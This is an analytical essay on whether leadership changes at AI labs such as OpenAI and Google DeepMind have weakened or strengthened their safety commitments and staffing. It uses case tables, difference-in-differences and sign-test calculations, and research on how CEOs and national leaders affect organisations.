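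On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing its work on the model and had voluntarily told the US government about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

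Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a critical risk, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, referred only to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first warning.

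OpenAI seems to have kept at least part of its commitment. It acted before it was sure of the rating, paused some training and added safeguards. But it did not stop all development, and the 2025 framework doesn't specify which safeguards are good enough for a critical model. OpenAI had to write that standard and then judge whether its safeguards met it, so outsiders could not use the framework to check the decision.

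In April 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical, but the rewrite came later than that. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had decided the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI may well have been right, since nobody writing in 2023 had seen a model like Astra, but it was rewriting the rule while the rule was delaying a valuable product.

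Whether the commitment has survived depends on what the new version requires for critical models. If it lets development continue while OpenAI works on safeguards, development of many models would never have to pause, and the old rule would have been used only once, in the August slowdown. If the new version keeps the halt and defines the safeguards, the commitment will be stronger than before.

By August 2026, Madry had left the company and both of his successors had other jobs there. The rule was still in place after all three had stopped leading Preparedness. But David Robinson, who led the drafting of the current version, did not resign until October, and Altman still had the final say. We therefore can't tell whether the rule would have had the same effect without Robinson or under another chief executive.

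### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the month the Superalignment team ended. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major model releases. Its first members included Altman, some other directors and five senior employees: Madry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Jakub Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight.

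In September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer a member. By April 2025, only two of the five employees, Pachocki and Knight, still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. The committee continued, and in November 2026 OpenAI described it as part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit parent.

Altman's exit from the committee probably made it more independent. He makes the final decision on releases, so as a member he had been helping to oversee himself. A researcher who only counted departures would treat his exit as a sign of instability.

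The committee still depends on what OpenAI's leaders tell it. Under the 2023 framework, the board was to receive the relevant documents without asking for them. The 2025 version no longer includes that requirement. It gives the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but a director has to know about a problem before asking for a report on it. The old board had much the same difficulty in 2023, when several directors no longer trusted what Altman told them.

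A board committee's stability also depends on the board's. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 left within weeks, and a safety committee made up of those directors would have lost most of its members. OpenAI's safety committee has lasted through a restructuring and many executive exits, but the company has not had another fight over control.

### Comparing leaders who left with leaders who stayed

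The table below sorts commitments by whether their author stayed and whether the lab kept them. "Author" means the person who led the work behind the commitment or, if no one person clearly led it, the chief executive.

| | Kept | Weakened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Author left or changed jobs** | OpenAI's limits on developing critical models (Madry) | OpenAI's 20% compute pledge (Sutskever and Leike); OpenAI's yearly safety drills (Madry) |
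| **Author stayed** | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (Altman); Meta's safety framework (Zuckerberg) | Anthropic's promise to pause (Amodei); OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access" for evaluators (Altman) |

Some of these placements are debatable. It is unclear whether OpenAI broke its compute pledge, because the wording could be read in several ways. Altman made his promise of access only about two months before the agreements that fell short of it, and OpenAI says it expects to do more.

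When a safety leader resigns and complains about a broken promise, journalists report both, but they may pay little attention when a company weakens a promise and nobody leaves. A researcher who collects cases from the news will therefore find many broken promises that involve a departure, and might conclude that departures cause companies to break promises.

Suppose a researcher finds ten commitments that labs weakened after the leader who made them left. To interpret that number, she also needs to know how many commitments labs kept after such a departure, and how many they kept and how many they weakened when the leader stayed.

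| | Kept | Weakened | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author left | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Author stayed, first possibility | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| Author stayed, second possibility | 27 | 3 | 10% |

In the first possibility, labs weaken half of their commitments whether or not the leader who made them leaves, so there is no sign that departures matter. In the second, labs weaken commitments much more often after the leader leaves. Both possibilities include the same ten cases she started with.

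A commitment's age can mislead her too. If a lab has a 20% chance of weakening each commitment in any given year, whoever is in charge, it will on average have weakened 20% of its commitments after one year and 49% after three (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). The leaders who made older commitments have also had more time to leave, so departures would seem to weaken commitments even if they had no effect. She could avoid this by comparing commitments of the same age.

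The Superalignment team was short of compute while Sutskever and Leike were still at OpenAI, so the problem with their pledge began before they left. If the table recorded whether a commitment's author was still at the lab when the problem began, the pledge would move to the bottom row.

The promise would also move to the bottom row if Altman counted as its author, which is reasonable, since he ran the company that made it. If the chief executive always counts as the author, every commitment in the table belongs in that row, because Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg all kept their jobs. These cases can show what happens to a promise when a safety leader leaves, but not under a new chief executive.

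Google DeepMind may provide that evidence. The company introduced its Frontier Safety Framework while Demis Hassabis was in charge, and Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced him in August 2026. Comparing the framework in force that July with the version in force two years later would show what had changed under Kavukcuoglu. The framework is public, which would help, but Sundar Pichai is above both men and might be responsible for any change.

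### What the law requires of any leader

Legal duties belong to the company, so a new chief executive inherits them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets its duties under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. One OpenAI company is responsible for complying in the United States, and another, based in Ireland, is responsible in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes, so a second board has some responsibility for safety.

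The document depends less on particular people than a team does. OpenAI's head of Preparedness, general counsel, head of safety systems and several others can all propose changes to it. The duties would remain even if the Preparedness job disappeared. OpenAI must also assess the document at least once every 12 months.

Outsiders should be able to spot changes more easily. OpenAI has to show any material change to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board, and publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A similar rule in 2025 might have required OpenAI to explain why it was ending the monthly Preparedness reports, if that counted as material.

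The legal framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

It even brought back a risk that OpenAI had dropped. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because it thought the risk did not fit the definition of severe harm. A year later, "harmful manipulation", including interference in elections, was one of the four risks in the legal document. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory, and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. OpenAI made this modest change without a new leader who cared more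 about manipulation.

The law can also limit a company's freedom to decide which models its promises cover. In April 2025, the day before it published the revised Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. It told TechCrunch that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Whether the law covers a model depends partly on how much computing power the developer used to train it, which is harder to dispute.

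Much remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The rule on critical models appears to be one of them. The highest cyber tier in the legal document describes almost the same abilities as the critical level, and OpenAI promises not to release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but the document does not require the company to halt development. A new chief executive could apparently delete that rule from the Preparedness Framework without changing the legal document.

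The company also writes its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. It may ask outside experts for advice, but the document doesn't require it to follow that advice.

OpenAI's account of its legal duties also includes no minimum for safety staff, money or compute. If a new leader cut a team of 60 alignment researchers to 30 but kept the people who test models and write the required reports, OpenAI could still publish every document on time. The cut would show up only in staff numbers, which the company would not have to publish.

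## What the cases show about cause when set side by side

Only two of the leadership changes at AI labs have usable figures for safety staff. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team grew after Demis Hassabis took over the merged unit in April 2023, while OpenAI's AGI safety staff shrank after most of its board left that November. The table lists these two cases alongside five other leadership changes and three large changes in safety work that happened without a change in leadership.

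| Case | Leadership event | Change in safety work | Quality of the figures | Main explanation other than a new leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2023 | New head of AI unit (Hassabis) | Up: AGI safety team grew | Fair: the team's own growth rates | ChatGPT; growth of the whole unit |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | New board | Down: AGI safety staff fell by almost half | Fair: a former employee's estimate | Safety team already short of compute |
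| Microsoft, March 2024 | New head of AI unit (Suleyman) | Unclear: more written rules | Poor: no count for his division | Earlier voluntary commitments |
| OpenAI, autumn 2024 | Exits of research executives | Down: AGI Readiness team closed | Poor: no count of who continued the work | The team's own head was leaving |
| Meta, 2025 | New head of AI (Wang); LeCun leaves | Up: more tests and fuller rules | Poor: test scores but no headcount | More capable models; new laws |
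| OpenAI, July 2026 | Exit of the head of safety | Unclear: safety teams moved under research | Poor: no headcount | Faster launches |
| Google, August 2026 | New head of AI unit (Kavukcuoglu) | Unclear: responsibility team moved | Poor: one count at one date | Late models; he may have been in charge already |
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | None | Down: ethics team cut from about 30 to none | Good: counts at several dates | Rush to sell OpenAI's models |
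| Anthropic, 2026 | None | Both: dropped its promise to pause, later moved staff to safety | Fair: company statements | Competition; faster AI progress |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | None | Up: paused training, moved compute to safety | Fair: one executive's percentage | The Hugging Face attack |

None of the seven leadership changes put a lasting new chief executive in charge of a whole company, so the table can only show what happened under new division heads, a new board or new safety leaders.

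Of those seven changes, two came with a rise in safety work, two with a fall, and three are unclear. The three cases without a leadership change are just as mixed, so a reader could not tell from the third column alone which companies had new leaders.

### How the cases were chosen

The first seven cases meet two conditions: control of a lab or of its safety work changed hands, and there is public evidence about what happened to safety work afterwards. The second condition biases the selection, because journalists are more likely to write about a dissolved team than about a growing one.

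Two reports from August 2024 show how differently growth and departures were publicised. On 20 August, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team reported its growth in one sentence of a long post on a forum for alignment researchers. Six days later, Goldman reported in Fortune, under a headline containing the word "exodus", that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left. Earlier that month, Fortune had used the same word in *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) for a much smaller event, in which two executives left and the president took a temporary break.

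The claim about OpenAI also grew as other writers repeated it. Daniel Kokotajlo had estimated a loss of 47%. By October, Obsolete had turned Fortune's "nearly half" into more than half. The same month, Fortune wrote that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had departed, which would include people who worked on the safety of existing products, whom Kokotajlo had not counted. All three articles go back to his estimate, so they are not independent evidence.

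Suppose ten safety teams grow and ten close over the same period. If journalists report eight of the closures and two of the expansions, 80% of the reported cases are closures, although closures and expansions were equally common.

Companies introduce the opposite bias. Microsoft made the growth of its responsible-AI staff a main point of its 2024 report but not of the next two. Google DeepMind's team gave its growth rates in 2024, but a team that had shrunk by 37% would be unlikely to volunteer the figure. For AGI safety staff, the only fall with a figure in the table was reported by a former employee, and the only rise by the team itself. These opposing biases may partly explain the even split between rises and falls.

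A better method is to choose the cases before looking at safety. A researcher could list every change of chief executive, AI head, board majority and safety head at the twelve companies with published safety frameworks, then look for what happened to safety work at each company. Many rows would be marked "unclear", as three are here, but they would show how much of the record is missing. A researcher who started from news stories about closed teams would not see those gaps.

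### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX's 2026 acquisition of xAI gave a frontier lab a new owner but changed little about who makes its decisions. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the same person had the most power over xAI's safety budget before and after the deal. The case therefore may not belong in the table.

The xAI deal could still have been useful as a case without a new leader, like Anthropic's in 2026. But that would require figures for xAI's safety staff before and after the deal, and Glass.ai counted them only once.

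The merger also makes later figures hard to interpret, because safety staff would be a much smaller share of the combined company even if nobody left. Repeating the Glass.ai count for the AI division alone would make the case usable, but it would still show the effect of a merger under one man rather than a change of leader.

### A difference-in-differences with real figures

The figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are just good enough to try the calculation economists use for such comparisons. OpenAI's AGI safety staff fell from about 30 to about 16 during 2024, a ratio of 0.53. Google DeepMind's team grew by 37% between the start of 2024 and 20 August, a ratio of 1.37.

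Ratios work better here than differences, because Google DeepMind gave its growth only as a percentage. Instead of subtracting one change from the other, we divide:

(16 ÷ 30) ÷ 1.37 = 0.53 ÷ 1.37 = 0.39

If OpenAI's group had grown as fast as Google DeepMind's, it would have had about 41 people in August 2024. It had 16, which is 39% of 41. (In logarithms this is an ordinary difference-in-differences: −0.63 − 0.31 = −0.94, and e to the power of −0.94 is 0.39.)

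It would be a mistake to conclude that the change of board caused OpenAI to lose 61% of its AGI safety staff.

The periods may not match. Kokotajlo described the departures as a slow and steady exodus in 2024, but he didn't date the starting figure of 30. If 30 was the number just before the board crisis, the comparison should include some of Google DeepMind's growth in 2023. If it was the number when he left in April 2024, the comparison should leave out the first three months of that year.

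Google DeepMind had also changed its leadership. The merger that put Hassabis in charge of Brain was less than a year old, and in February 2024 the company had announced a new safety organisation under Anca Dragan. If those changes increased hiring, some of the 37% resulted from leadership, and the calculation wrongly treats it as what would have happened anyway.

The table shows how much these problems could matter. It assumes that Google DeepMind's team grew at a steady rate within each year, and the last two rows use invented figures.

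| Assumption | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As calculated above | 0.53 | 1.37 | 0.39 |
| The count of 30 dates from early November 2023 | 0.53 | 1.45 | 0.37 |
| The count of 30 dates from early April 2024 | 0.53 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| Google DeepMind would have grown by only 10% without its own changes | 0.53 | 1.10 | 0.48 |
| Google DeepMind had 40 staff in August 2024, three of them from OpenAI | 0.53 | 1.27 | 0.42 |

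The last row concerns staff who move between labs. Anyone who leaves OpenAI for the comparison lab counts twice, as a loss at OpenAI and a gain at the other lab. Goldman named ten people who had left but did not report where most of them went. At least one, John Schulman, went to Anthropic. His move would matter a great deal in a comparison with Anthropic, but it does not affect Google DeepMind's figure.

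Suppose Anthropic's AGI safety staff grew from 30 to 41, and five of the newcomers came from OpenAI. The comparison ratio would be 1.37 again. Without those five it would be 1.20, and the result would be 0.44 instead of 0.39. Moves to Anthropic could also affect Google DeepMind indirectly. If Anthropic fills its posts with people from OpenAI, other applicants may take jobs at Google DeepMind instead.

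If all 14 people who left OpenAI had found similar work at rivals, they would still be working in the field, even though OpenAI would have lost nearly half its AGI safety staff. Whether that loss is serious depends partly on whether a safety researcher at Anthropic can influence a model that OpenAI is training.

None of these corrections brings the result close to 1. OpenAI's AGI safety staff clearly fell behind Google DeepMind's in 2024. But the calculation can't show why, because the 0.39 combines the effects of several conditions at OpenAI. Altman was chief executive throughout, Ilya Sutskever had stopped coming to work, the board was new, and the company was putting more effort into products.

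Google DeepMind's team grew by 39% in 2023, but no comparable figure for OpenAI's team is public. If OpenAI's team grew at a similar rate that year, the sudden divergence between the two teams in 2024 would be a good reason to look for a cause at OpenAI around that time.

### What five cases could prove

Another approach, called a sign test, counts only the direction of each change, not its size. If new leaders have no effect on safety work, and rises and falls are otherwise equally likely, each case is like a coin toss.

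Someone working from news reports could easily find five falls in five cases: Google's Responsible Innovation team, and OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness teams. Each of them closed, or reportedly closed, around the time that a leader left or changed jobs. The probability of getting five falls by chance is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

Researchers often treat anything below 5% as evidence against chance, so this looks impressive. But OpenAI denies that it disbanded Preparedness. If work on catastrophic risks in fact expanded that summer, there would be four falls and one rise. Any of the five cases could have been the exception, so there are five ways to get exactly four falls and one way to get all five:

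(5 + 1)/32 = 6/32 ≈ 19%

One disputed case can therefore turn an apparently significant result into a weak one. With five cases, the p-value can be below 5% only if all five agree. Allowing for one exception requires at least eight cases, because the probability of at least seven falls in eight is 9/256, or 3.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but they are not. Four of the five teams were at OpenAI, under the same chief executive, and when AGI Readiness closed, some of its projects moved to Mission Alignment. If each company counts only once, there are two falls in two cases, which has a probability of 1/4. Even that may be too low, because Google and OpenAI were reacting to each other.

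News coverage can also create a false pattern. If 80% of recorded cases are closures only because journalists report closures more often, a researcher who looks at five recorded cases has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding that all five are closures, even if new leaders had no effect.

The ten cases in the table do not support the idea that new leaders reduce safety work. Safety work changed in a clear direction after four of the leadership changes, and it fell after two of those. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of at least two falls in four cases would be 11/16, or 69%.

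However, a sign test can only detect an effect of leadership if leaders all push the same way. If Hassabis increased safety work and OpenAI's new board reduced it, leadership mattered in both cases, but the test would show no effect. Economists who study leaders have run into the same problem.

### Studies with better designs

Bertrand and Schoar followed slightly over 500 managers as they moved among about 600 large American firms from 1969 to 1999. They included only managers who spent at least three years at each firm. They first accounted for the year, the firm's lasting traits and changes in its circumstances, then checked how much more of the variation they could explain by knowing who the managers were.

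On average, it was more than four percentage points. For research and development, probably the closest of their measures to safety research, it was five. Managers also tended to repeat their choices. An extra percentage point of debt at a manager's first firm was associated with about half a point extra at the second.

Bertrand and Schoar then repeated the test as if each manager had arrived three years earlier. The link between the two firms nearly vanished, so the policies seem to have changed only after the managers arrived. But they acknowledged that a board could want a new policy and wait for the new manager before starting it. They also wrote that they were not trying to estimate a causal effect, because companies don't choose executives at random.

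*Evaluating the Impact of The Boss*, a 2012 draft by Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, gives an example of the problem. A company that wants to borrow more may hire a chief executive because she has experience with debt. Borrowing then rises at both of her firms, but the second firm's board had decided to borrow more before it hired her.

Chance departures avoid this problem because no board chose the moment. *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) compared them with ordinary departures. An early version, which the economists summarised in *Managers Who Lack Style* (introduced by Small, 2011), covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. The economists found no significant unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability after departures due to death, health problems or, in some tests, normal retirement.

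The published article reaches a similar conclusion about chance departures but finds unusually large policy changes after other departures. These changes were larger when the board probably had more candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this to mean that managers can affect policy, but in ways the board expects when it hires them. So a big change under a new leader may mostly reflect what the board wanted.

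In *Do CEOs Matter*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) studied chief executives' temporary absences rather than their replacements, matching Danish hospital records to 12,753 firms between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced the firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. Investment fell too. The effect of other senior managers' stays was about half as large.

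Poor company results might make a chief executive ill, so the study repeated its analysis using only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress. It also repeated the analysis using only the deadliest diseases, since few people would postpone treatment for those until a quiet period at work. The findings held up. The study is therefore good evidence that a firm suffers when its chief executive is away, but it doesn't show what a different leader would have done, because it compares a healthy leader with the same leader in hospital.

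In *Do Leaders Matter*, Jones and Olken (2005) identified 57 national leaders since the Second World War who had died in office from natural causes or accidents, and compared their countries' economic growth in the five years before and after each death. They left out assassinations, because a bad economy might provoke one.

Their test looks for unusually large changes in either direction. The variance of the change in growth when a leader dies is

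2σ²/T + 2θ²s²(1 − ρ)

Here σ² is the ordinary variation in a country's growth from year to year, and T is the number of years averaged on each side. θ is how strongly leaders affect growth, s² is how much leaders differ in quality, and ρ is how similar a leader is to the one before. If leaders don't matter, θ is zero and only the first term is left. Jones and Olken found that the variance was 31% higher than the first term alone. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year.

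The average change was almost zero (−0.1 points) because some countries did better after a death and others did worse, so a sign test would not have detected the effect.

The effect was strong in autocracies, particularly those without political parties or a legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but only about two dozen of the deaths happened there, so they could have missed a modest effect.

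### Why the studies disagree

The most recent study may explain why leaders' deaths seemed to matter for countries but not for American companies. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) examine 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American firms between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them sudden. They say Fee and colleagues used 109 deaths.

On average, a sudden death hardly changed a firm's share price over four days. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Changes in profitability were also tiny on average but unusually widely spread. The firms whose shares had fallen most also tended to perform worse afterwards, so investors were not simply panicking.

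Jenter and colleagues found no such spread in performance after deaths that followed an illness. Fee and colleagues analysed both kinds of death together, which could have hidden the effect of sudden deaths. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle the dispute over policies. After sudden deaths, Jenter and colleagues found unusually large changes in sales growth, dividends and cash holdings, but only modest evidence that average policies changed.

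For AI labs, policy matters more, because allocating resources to safety is a policy decision. A new leader could make a company more profitable without moving anyone into or out of safety. Jones and Olken's results for governments are also uneven, with clear changes in monetary policy but ambiguous evidence on fiscal and trade policy. Even a powerful leader may therefore change some policies but not others, and none of these studies measured anything like safety staff.

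The disagreement affects how to read the table. If Bertrand and Schoar are right that managers carry their habits with them, Alexandr Wang's record at Scale AI is a useful guide to what he would do at Meta. If Fee and colleagues are right, it makes more sense to ask what Zuckerberg wanted when he hired Wang. Both views fit the facts that Meta hired someone from a company that did safety research and that Meta later published more about safety.

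Jenter and colleagues' results offer a possible explanation for the even split between rises and falls, but they don't make it easier to tell whether the new leaders caused the changes. We might expect two rises and two falls if leaders had no effect, or if they had large effects in different directions. To tell which, we would need to know how much safety work normally changes in a year without a new leader, and the three cases at the bottom of the table suggest that it can change a lot.

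A successor's similarity to the previous leader also matters. The second term in Jones and Olken's formula shrinks towards zero as ρ approaches 1, even if leaders have a great deal of influence. Koray Kavukcuoglu was running much of Google DeepMind's work before he replaced Hassabis. If safety staffing there barely changes over the next two years, the reason may be that the two men have similar priorities, and the result would be weak evidence of what an outsider would have done.

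The studies agree more on where leaders matter. Jones and Olken found the largest effects where leaders faced few constraints. Bennedsen and colleagues found large effects in family firms and firms without boards, as well as in growing firms and industries with highly educated staff. AI labs are growing quickly and employ many highly educated people, so their leaders may well matter more than most. The finding about constraints also suggests that Zuckerberg's views should affect safety at Meta more than Hassabis's did at Google, where Pichai was above him. This is a guess based on studies of Danish companies and national governments, but researchers could test it if labs published comparable figures.

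### No chance departures

Directors, executives or the departing leaders themselves decided on each leadership change in the table, so none happened by chance. Their reasons for the change could also have affected safety.

The closest case outside the table is Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI, which resembles the hospital stays in Denmark. If OpenAI released monthly records, a researcher could check whether launches sped up or safety reviews got shorter while she was away. The comparison would have to end before the week she stepped down, because OpenAI merged safety and research that week, which would make the later months hard to use.

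A better case could take a very long time to appear. In the 2012 draft, Bennedsen and colleagues reported that a firm's chief executive died in only 0.2% of the years they observed. At that rate, the twelve companies with published safety frameworks would together have one death about every 42 years. Hospital stays of five days or more occurred in 2.1% of the years, which would give one case about every four years if the companies disclosed them.

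A single leader's death would not show much about cause either. *Leader Value Added*, a study of how much individual national leaders contributed to growth, notes that Jones and Olken's result shows leaders matter in general but reveals little about any particular leader. Even with 57 chance departures at AI labs, a researcher might learn that leaders affect safety spending and still not know whether Altman had raised or lowered safety spending at OpenAI.
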